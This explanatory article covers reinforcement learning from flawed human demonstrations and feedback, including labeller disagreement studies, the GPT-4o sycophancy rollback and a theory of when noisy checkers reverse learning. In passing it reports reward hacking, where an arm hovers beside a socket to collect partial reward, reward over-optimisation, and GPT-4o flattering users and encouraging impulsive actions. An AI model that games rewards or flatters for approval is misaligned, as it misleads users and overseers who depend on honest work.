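# Reinforcement learning from flawed human demonstrations and feedback: oscillation, below-baseline performance and robust methods

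## How machines learn from human demonstrations and judgements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or tidying a kitchen, have no good formula for that score, so engineers turn to people, who show the machine what to do, take over when it goes wrong, or judge its attempts. Chatbots and robots both learn this way. But people get tired, make mistakes, contradict one another and often perform the task imperfectly, and the machine picks up their mistakes along with their knowledge. Sometimes the mistakes only make training longer. In other cases, performance swings back and forth or ends up worse than it would have been without human help.

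Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The agents learned most of the tasks with thirty minutes to five hours of human time per task.

### The learning loop

A robot arm learning to push a plug into a wall socket might get a reading from its camera and joint sensors, called the state, ten times a second. A policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, here a small movement of the gripper. In current systems the policy is a neural network, which usually outputs probabilities over possible movements. After the arm moves, the sensors give a new state and the learning algorithm receives a reward, for instance 1 if the plug is in and 0 if it is not. The algorithm adjusts the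 network to make movements that led to reward more likely, and the loop repeats.

The goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a whole attempt, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, an insertion at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and one at step 100 about 0.37, so faster insertions count for more. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state.

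Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that algorithms also differ in what data they can use. Some learn only from data the current policy has just produced. Others, called off-policy algorithms, draw on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that may come from other sources. This buffer can hold recordings of a human operator as well as the robot's own attempts.

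A human operator is involved because an untrained arm may move around for hours without touching the socket, and it learns nothing if it never receives a reward. The designer can add partial rewards, such as one for bringing the plug close to the socket, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that such additions create loopholes. In the plug task, the arm can keep collecting the reward for closeness by hovering beside the socket without inserting the plug.

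### What people contribute

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. The operator steers the arm through twenty insertions with a hand controller while the computer logs each state and the action the operator took. Behaviour cloning applies ordinary supervised learning to this log. It trains the policy to imitate the operator, without a reward, by minimising −Σ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the operator's action a in state s. Its known weakness is that errors compound, as *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on learning from human interventions, notes. If a small error brings the plug to an angle that never occurred in the recordings, the policy has no example to follow, and its next error is likely to be larger. Kaufmann and colleagues add that learning from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate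 the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Demonstrations can also go into the replay buffer. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for industrial assembly, a skilled operator records movements before training begins, and the learner then samples equally from those recordings and from the robot's later experience. The reward helps determine the value of each recorded action, so a clumsy demonstration need not limit how well the robot performs. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, reports that HIL-SERL achieved near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks after one to two hours of training on real robots. HIL-SERL mixes old and new data in the same way, and adds a learned success detector and human takeovers.

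In an intervention, a human operator takes over control from the robot. For example, the operator sees the arm moving a plug towards the rim of the socket, presses a button and steers. This gives the system a sign that something was wrong and an example of what to do about it. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) flags every stored moment with 1 for a human action or 0 for the robot's own, and puts human actions in a separate buffer as well as the common one.

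There is less agreement on how to use the corrections. *Q-OIL* divides earlier work into methods that clone the corrections, methods that turn them into rewards, and methods that feed them to a reinforcement learning algorithm as experience. Cloning is stable but conservative, according to *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026). The same paper adds that the operator's corrections in the mixed buffer may be far from anything the current policy would do, and that an algorithm that imitates everything in the buffer pulls the policy towards several different styles of movement in turn.

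Rating is less demanding, because the person only watches an attempt and gives it a mark. But a mark has no fixed point of reference, so a rater who gives one insertion a 6 has to remember, two hundred insertions later, what a 6 looked like. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) also report that raters tend to give more positive marks than negative ones, in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, which classifies the kinds of feedback and their qualities.

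In a comparison, the rater sees two attempts and says which was better, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. The rater needs no skill with the controller and no personal rating scale, and Kaufmann and colleagues judge comparisons generally easier to supply than ratings. However, each label carries little information, so a learner may credit the wrong feature of the winning attempt. The best choice of input depends partly on how reliable the person is. Their survey describes work by Ghosal and co-authors in which demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the person was highly rational, while comparisons were preferable when the person was less so.

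### From comparisons to a policy

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs numbers, and a preference label is not a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Each attempt has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose the plug slides straight in during attempt A, with r(A) = 2.0, but scrapes along the rim first in attempt B, with r(B) = 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A in about 82 of 100 comparisons. The model allows for only one pattern of human error, in which mistakes are common when the scores are close and very rare when they are far apart. At a difference of 6,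 it predicts about one mistake in 400 comparisons.

In practice the scores are unknown, so they have to be learned by a reward model, a network that takes in an attempt and outputs a number. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels, which pushes up the score of the attempt the rater chose and pushes down the other. The push is larger when the label conflicts more with the current scores. In the plug example, a label for A gives a push of 0.18 and a label for B gives a push of 0.82, so a mistaken label pushes about four and a half times as hard as a correct one. The pushes cancel out when 18% of the labels favour B.

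For language models the standard procedure has three steps, which Lambert (2025) sets out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

1. Engineers train a model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their labels. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number.
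3. The language model, now the policy, writes answers to new questions. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Here the state is the question and the action is the whole answer, which receives a single score. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time. The policy produced new clips, people compared some of them, and these comparisons updated the reward model. In such a system, the reward the policy is trained to maximize keeps changing, even if every label is correct.

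A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well and are bad, the failure called over-optimisation. The common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference policy, normally the one training began with, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over the answers the current policy gives, of log(π/π_ref). If training has made some answer twenty times as likely as it was, that answer contributes log 20, about 3. With β = 0.1 this costs 0.3 points of reward, and with β = 1 it costs 3 points. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to home and limits what bad labels can do to it, but it limits what good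 labels can do as well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant of this procedure that matters for the experiments on language models. It trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO's loss uses an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the reference policy. This implicit reward replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a wrong label affects the policy directly.

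Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reward but drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same question, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first receives +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, and training makes the first more likely and the others less likely.

### How human input goes wrong

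Metz and colleagues separate two properties of good feedback. Feedback is precise if a person shown the same thing twice responds the same way, and unbiased if its errors do not lean in one direction. Imprecision produces random errors, which fall evenly and tend to cancel as data accumulates, while bias produces systematic errors, which recur in the same situations and do not cancel however much data there is. Most of the flaws below can take either form, depending on their cause.

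The flaw that seems mildest is the suboptimal action. The operator gets the plug in by a detour, or pulls the arm back much further than necessary. The record is accurate, but a better action existed. If every operator makes the same detour, the error is systematic. Designers of robot systems have begun to allow for suboptimal actions, but *OHP-RL* (2026) observes that recent methods that recognise suboptimal interventions still use them mainly through partial imitation, which weakens their influence on the policy.

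Raters sometimes press the wrong button by accident. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, such slips are extremely rare in easy comparisons, but people make them even then. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the right answer. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% and limits how far one clearly wrong label can shift the scores.

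People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If one rater wants the plug in quickly and another wants no scratches on the socket, each may be consistent, but no single score fits both. Disagreement is common. In two language-model projects that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, researchers in one and hired labellers in the other agreed among themselves only about 73% of the time.

People also contradict themselves. Psychological research in the same survey indicates that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had, so the order of the questions, the previous example and fatigue all affect their answers. Their standards also shift as the robot improves, so a fumbling insertion that earns praise on the first day may earn a complaint on the third. Someone who attends to speed in one comparison and to gentleness in the next can prefer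 A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent this cycle, since r(A) would have to be greater than itself.

Anyone who supervises a machine in real time reacts with a delay. If an operator needs half a second to react and a robot arm acts ten times a second, the arm takes five more actions before the operator presses the button, and a learner that penalizes the latest action penalizes the wrong one. Because the feedback is always late, more data does not average out the error. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) lists latency, fatigue and cost as reasons why human supervision limits the length and scale of training.

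Human judgements can also be systematically biased. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a machine that learned behaviour that looked right only from the raters' camera angle, so adding more raters with the same view would not have corrected the mistake. They also cite evidence that people who judge chatbot answers favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is harder to check.

### What can happen to the learner

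The least harmful outcome is slower learning, where the arm needs more labels or more hours to reach the same success rate as with clean input. A worse outcome is that the success rate levels off lower and further training does not raise it. The two look alike early on, so researchers cannot distinguish them if they stop an experiment too soon.

Oscillation means that the policy, or its performance, swings back and forth during training without settling. For example, a robot arm learning to insert a plug might succeed nine times in ten on Monday, four on Tuesday and nine again on Wednesday. Oscillation occurs within a single training run, so it differs from variation between runs. Five runs may end at different scores even though each improved smoothly, and averaging over runs can hide the swings within them.

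Collapse is a fall in performance or variety from which the learner does not recover. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on real robots, the model deteriorated quickly after a period without successful exploration, and recovery became nearly impossible. The researchers used demonstrations and human guidance to counter this collapse, which flawed human input had not caused, but they found that the benefit of replaying demonstrations depended heavily on the operators' habits. In language models, collapse may mean that the policy gives much the same answer to everything. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, lists this mode collapse among the documented failures of training on human feedback.

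The last outcome, a result below baseline, describes only a run's final performance. A run can finish above or below baseline whether or not it oscillates during training. The result is meaningful only if the baseline is specified.

### Three baselines

Three baselines are in common use. The starting policy is the machine's behaviour before the training in question. Learning without human input uses the same algorithm with only an automatic reward, such as a signal from a sensor in the socket. Imitation alone is behaviour cloning on the demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The invented scores below are the number of successful insertions in 100 attempts by an arm that began with some training in simulation.

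| Policy | After 2 hours | After 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40 | 40 |
| Learning without human input | 45 | 90 |
| Imitation alone | 70 | 70 |
| Reinforcement learning with flawed corrections | 75 | 80 |

After two hours, the run with human corrections beats all three baselines. After twenty hours, it still beats the starting policy and imitation, but it scores ten points below the arm that learned alone. The corrections sped up early learning but lowered the final score, and a researcher could truthfully report either effect alone. A final score of 35 would be a much more serious failure, because the arm would have done better with no further training.

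Baselines are sometimes the same or unavailable. A chatbot's starting policy is usually also the imitation baseline, because the first step of the standard procedure trains it on example answers. A task like writing a kind letter has no automatic reward, so nobody can train a system without human input to compare against. For tasks that do have such a reward, Christiano and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning on the true reward, and human feedback gave the better result on some of them.

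## Human error in real labelling work and deployed chatbots

Most labelling projects have no answer key, so researchers usually judge the quality of preference labels by how often labellers agree. Agreement is easy to measure but only loosely related to error.

### How often people agree

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compiled rates from earlier work and put the share of noisy preference pairs at 20–40%. They counted a pair as noisy if its label differed from a ground truth, such as an expert's choice. Many of the rates in their table are for AI systems and reward models used in place of people. They gave a rate of 19–37% for human labels, which they attributed to crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots.

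The original study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), instead measured how often labellers agreed with each other. The 19% and 37% match the rates at which two labellers disagreed. Most of the 58 labellers were graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts. When both labellers picked a winner, they picked the same one 81% of the time. Agreement fell to 63% when ties were included, since one labeller could call a tie where another saw a narrow win. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them.

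Later studies found both lower and higher agreement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a language model. At first, a preference taken from one researcher's scores matched another's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not improve agreement with colleagues outside the pair, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for labels that the researcher had also marked as strongly confident.

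The finished test keeps 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match these labels 77% of the time. This estimate is indirect, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. They instead drew a score for each proposal from the other researchers available and checked which was higher. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both, the labels matched 83% of the time. Both figures apply to the clearest cases, because the confidence and score requirements removed most of the close ones.

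*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with AI-written research reports. Fifty paid participants with advanced degrees and a background in computing compared ten pairs of reports, and two people who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time. Agreement was higher in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where people reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80 over 1,994 items. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, so 0.80 means agreement on about 90% of items if two labels are equally common.

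A simple calculation shows what such rates could mean. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

With 81% agreement, e is about 0.11, so each MT-Bench labeller would be wrong in about 11% of comparisons, well below the 19% that Gao and colleagues list as noise.

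| Comparison | Agreement | Error rate under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, no ties (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*) | 81% | 11% |
| Safety proposals, confident labels after discussion (Baig and colleagues) | 68% | 20% |
| AI-written research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | 58% | 30% |
| Safety proposals, all labels before discussion (Baig and colleagues) | 53% | 38% |

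### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Both assumptions often fail. Raters who see the same misleading camera angle can agree perfectly and all be wrong, so the true error rate may be much higher than the formula's estimate. It may also be much lower, because two people can disagree without either making a mistake.

Anyone can check some errors in human labels, such as a database query that does not answer its question, but there is rarely such a standard for judging chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements in human-labelled preference data by cause and found that most came from factors such as underspecified tasks or the style of the answers. If a user asks how to cook rice without mentioning the equipment, one labeller may prefer the answer for a saucepan and another the answer for a rice cooker.

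Experts can disagree even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with a shared scoring guide for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide, and least about answers on attention deficit disorder.

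The lowest figure was for "boundaries", or how clearly an answer states the limits of a chatbot. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5. A colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI. The colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Three people are too few to show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, but neither of these two was being careless. Averaging their 2 and 4 gives a 3, which fits neither standard, and more ratings from the same two people would not change that.

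Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Only these two causes, about a quarter of the total, are errors in the ordinary sense. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. One side of such a dispute may well be wrong, but nobody can tell which without running the experiment. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

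Labellers may also be only weakly attached to their choices. When MT-Bench labellers disagreed with GPT-4 and were shown its judgement, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had presumably made a mistake, and others may have found both answers defensible or deferred to the model.

The right response to disagreement between labellers depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting mistakes and unclear guidelines, but recording differences that come from personal beliefs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random from systematic variation because a model can learn the systematic part. For example, a reward model given each labeller's identity could learn that one psychiatrist marks boundaries strictly. The standard procedure discards this information by pooling all the labels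 and fitting a single score. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that the method of combining labels determines which interpretations reach the learner.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking one person to mark the same thing twice comes closer to measuring error than comparing different people's marks, because differences in values between people cannot explain why one person's marks differ. However, a person can also change their mind for good reasons.

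Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated very similar items. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of such pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%. The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in meaning, and one request in each was more harmful. For the three pairs with the same meaning, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

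Some cases are extreme. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical wording. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the repeated item was identical and the scores clashed, and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers by people who have no real opinion but must enter something. Raters have very little to form an opinion about in a greeting, so a forced score for it carries almost no information.

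Such noise does not always cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were on average 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Part of this difference may come from the scale itself, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also found no personal characteristic that would let a company screen out such raters in advance.

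### Ninety people rating a robot

People may label harm inconsistently because it is difficult to judge. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested a much easier judgement. They filmed a robot arm trying to press a green button. The arm could move left, right, backward, forward or down, four or five centimetres at a time. Its policy was only partly trained, so it made both good and bad moves. They cut six attempts, three successful and three failed, into 100 three-second clips, each showing one action.

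Ninety online workers watched the clips in order and rated every action. Half used a binary scale (good or bad), and the other half used a scalar scale from 0 to 10. After the hundredth clip, the same 100 clips played again without the workers being told. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand had not noticed the repetition. Each new clip appeared only after the worker had rated the last one, which prevented the timing errors that people often make when they take over a moving robot.

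On average, workers using the good-or-bad scale repeated their rating of a clip 76.3% of the time. Workers using the 0–10 scale repeated their exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two scales are about equally consistent if small mismatches are allowed. But that allowance is generous, because someone picking numbers at random would land within two points of their first choice about 40% of the time, compared with a 50% chance of repeating a random good-or-bad rating.

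By the formula above, a self-agreement of 76.3% corresponds to a wrong rating on about 14% of clips. This estimate again assumes random slips, but the workers' changes were partly systematic. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating shifted noticeably between the first and second rounds, and for 48 of them it rose, even though the robot's behaviour was identical. After correcting for the number of tests, the change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 scalar raters. A learner that treated these ratings as accurate would have rated some actions as better on the second viewing than on the first.

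The workers also differed from one another. A typical binary rater's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the same group, and a typical scalar rater's differed significantly from those of 84%. One person's 7 may therefore mean roughly the same as another's 5.

An easy task does not guarantee consistent labels. The study cannot show how much of the inconsistency came from inattention, because the researchers deliberately did not limit recruitment to top-rated workers, and each person rated 200 very short clips in about half an hour. Some clips may also have been hard to judge, since a small sideways movement is neither clearly good nor clearly bad and the binary scale forced a choice.

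Inconsistent ratings can still be useful. Yu and colleagues compared binary and scalar ratings with the quantities that three learning algorithms try to estimate from them, such as the relative value of each action, and found no significant difference between the two scales. They then built a filter called STEADY, which models scalar ratings as a mixture of a positive and a negative distribution, assigns each rating to one of them and rescales it into a measure of confidence. In a robot reaching task with ratings from non-experts, models trained on the filtered scalar ratings outperformed those trained on binary or raw scalar ratings.

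### Working conditions

Commercial labellers face pressures that participants in a half-hour study do not. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America with TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Many tasks come with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers given such estimates felt that the time was often too short for accurate work. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem for workers.

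Pay may also add to the hurry. The median wage was $15 an hour, two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Haste would mostly cause random errors. Poor training and vague criteria are more likely to cause systematic ones, because many workers may make the same guess when the instructions leave something out. But the survey recorded workers' opinions of their conditions, gathered by a union with an interest in the result, and did not measure the accuracy of their labels. The participants also do different jobs, and one of those quoted rates the quality of Google's search results.

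Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models were fired for using AI tools. OpenAI relies on these contractors for human judgement, and internal documents forbid them to use AI. One document mentions more than ten thousand contractors across projects. A contractor told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which supplies some of the workers, confirmed that it immediately removes anyone it finds using AI.

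To detect AI use, the documents tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI detection software, which the documents call unreliable. Warning signs include repetitive words and very fast completion. A labeller who uses AI carefully could easily pass this check, so the number of dismissals does not measure how many AI-made labels remain in the data.

AI-made labels are also not necessarily less accurate than human ones. On MT-Bench in 2023, GPT-4 agreed with the human labellers 85% of the time, slightly more than the labellers agreed with one another. The same study found that most of the AI judges favoured whichever answer came first, and that all of them could favour longer answers that added nothing. If hundreds of contractors consult the same chatbot, their seemingly independent labels share its biases. The contractors would then agree more often, which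 would look like an improvement in an ordinary quality check.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference given the hundreds of other raters. Simple arithmetic supports that doubt for a single saboteur. If 2% of all labels came from people who chose at random, about half of those labels would be right by luck, and the overall error rate would rise by at most one percentage point. If those people always picked the worse answer, it would rise by at most two.

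The survey and Cox's reporting show that errors enter the data and give plausible reasons for them, but they do not show that any chatbot became worse as a result. Nobody outside the companies knows how many bad labels passed review, which models were trained on them or how much weight they carried in training. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the suspect labels and compare the results.

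### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

Some of OpenAI's contractors check whether ChatGPT's answers are too sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. In April 2025 the company released an update with this fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how human feedback entered the training of ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week by the company's count.

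OpenAI trains its model updates with several reward signals at once, based on whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, whether users like them, and other criteria. The relative weight of each signal affects the result. The April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included other changes, such as to how the model uses memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

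The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In OpenAI's tests before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update based on the positive user results and later said this was "the wrong call".

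OpenAI's user trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had introduced as a reward. A model that learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well in both training and testing. Users who press thumbs-up on a flattering answer may be accurately reporting that they enjoyed it. The error is in treating their enjoyment as a measure of good advice. Because this error favours flattery in every such conversation, adding participants to the trial would not have corrected it.

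OpenAI responded mainly by changing its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to let problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the days after the rollback, adds that the company was revising how it collects feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

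The role of user ratings in the problem is less certain. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account was more cautious, giving an early assessment that each of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably amplified the shift. If so, the ratings did harm partly by diluting a better signal, and might have been harmless with a smaller weight. Memory may also have made sycophancy worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

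The account gives no results for the same update without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of the other changes. It also gives no sycophancy scores from before and after the update. OpenAI judged the update worse than the previous release, but that release was not the update's starting policy, because the company trains each update anew from a base model. The case resembles over-optimisation, but without a record of the reward during training, this remains an interpretation.

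## When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

A thumbs-up for a flattering but bad answer can do a different amount of damage from a thumbs-down for a blunt but good one. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out when such errors only delay a language model's training and when they make the model worse. Their theory covers GRPO with a checker, which can be a person, another language model or a set of automatic tests, that marks each answer 1 or 0.

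### Youden's index

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts. Youden's index, a statistic from 1950, is the difference:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. It is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to J. If 98% of a model's answers to a question are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is 98% accurate, but its J is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

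If a rater misjudges right and wrong answers with the same probability e, then J = 1 − 2e. The error rates of 11% to 38% estimated earlier from agreement between labellers would give J values from 0.78 down to 0.24, all positive. But those estimates assumed that errors are random and independent, and they came from comparisons between answers rather than verdicts on single answers.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction

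Suppose a model answers one question many times and a share p of its answers is wrong. Right answers receive an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, and wrong answers receive one equal to the false-positive rate. The gap between them is J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation s, which makes the gap J/s. If a share q of all the answers receives a reward, s = √(q(1 − q)).

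In the simplest version of the theory, a single adjustable number z sets the share of wrong answers, with p = sigmoid(z). The expected change in z is proportional to −p(1 − p) × J/s, because the algorithm learns by contrast and needs both right and wrong answers to compare. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²,

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, so J alone decides the direction. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0 from any starting point. If J is negative, it rises towards 1. If J is 0, there is no systematic movement, although chance in sampling still shifts the policy.

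A smaller positive J slows this movement without changing where it ends. But a model that never produces a right answer has p = 1 and stays there, because even a perfect checker has no right answers to reward.

### Two worked cases

A checker that accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones has J = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, it rewards about 37 or 38 of the right answers and 12 or 13 of the wrong ones. With this even split, the equation gives exactly half the learning speed of a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues therefore estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

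The delay grows as the model improves. With a perfect checker, nearly all the rewards are eventually the same, so s is small and the rare mistake stands out. If the checker rejects a quarter of the right answers, s stays large and the model's mistakes are hard to distinguish from the checker's random rejections.

A checker that accepts 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones has J = −0.1. Given 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it rewards about 25 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers more common. The times below come from solving the equation for each checker. They are scaled so that the perfect checker takes 100 steps to cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10%.

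| Checker | Steps from 50% to 10% wrong | Steps from 50% to 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, J = 1 | 100 | 370 |
| 25% false positives, 25% false negatives, J = 0.5 | 240 | 1,800 |
| 60% false positives, 50% false negatives, J = −0.1 | Never (90% wrong after about 1,230) | Never |

Rad and colleagues show that with the usual KL penalty, the share of wrong answers settles where the reward balances the penalty's pull toward the starting policy. A noisier checker weakens the effect of the reward, so it raises the final share of wrong answers as well as the training time. For example, suppose half the answers are wrong at the start and η is 20 times the weight of the penalty. In the two-outcome version of the theory, the wrong share settles at about 3% with the perfect checker, 11% with J = 0.5 and 70% with J = −0.1. In the last case, the penalty prevents complete failure, but the model still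 ends up worse than its starting policy.

### A test on code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, with automatic tests for each. To imitate a faulty checker, they randomly reversed test verdicts at chosen rates. Each run sampled eight answers per problem, used no KL penalty and lasted 1,410 steps. They did five runs for each setting and measured how often the model solved a validation problem on the first attempt. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

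| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved | Change from starting policy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Training switched from improving the model to harming it at the point the theory predicted. Even a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs improved the model, while one slightly worse than chance left it almost unable to solve the problems.

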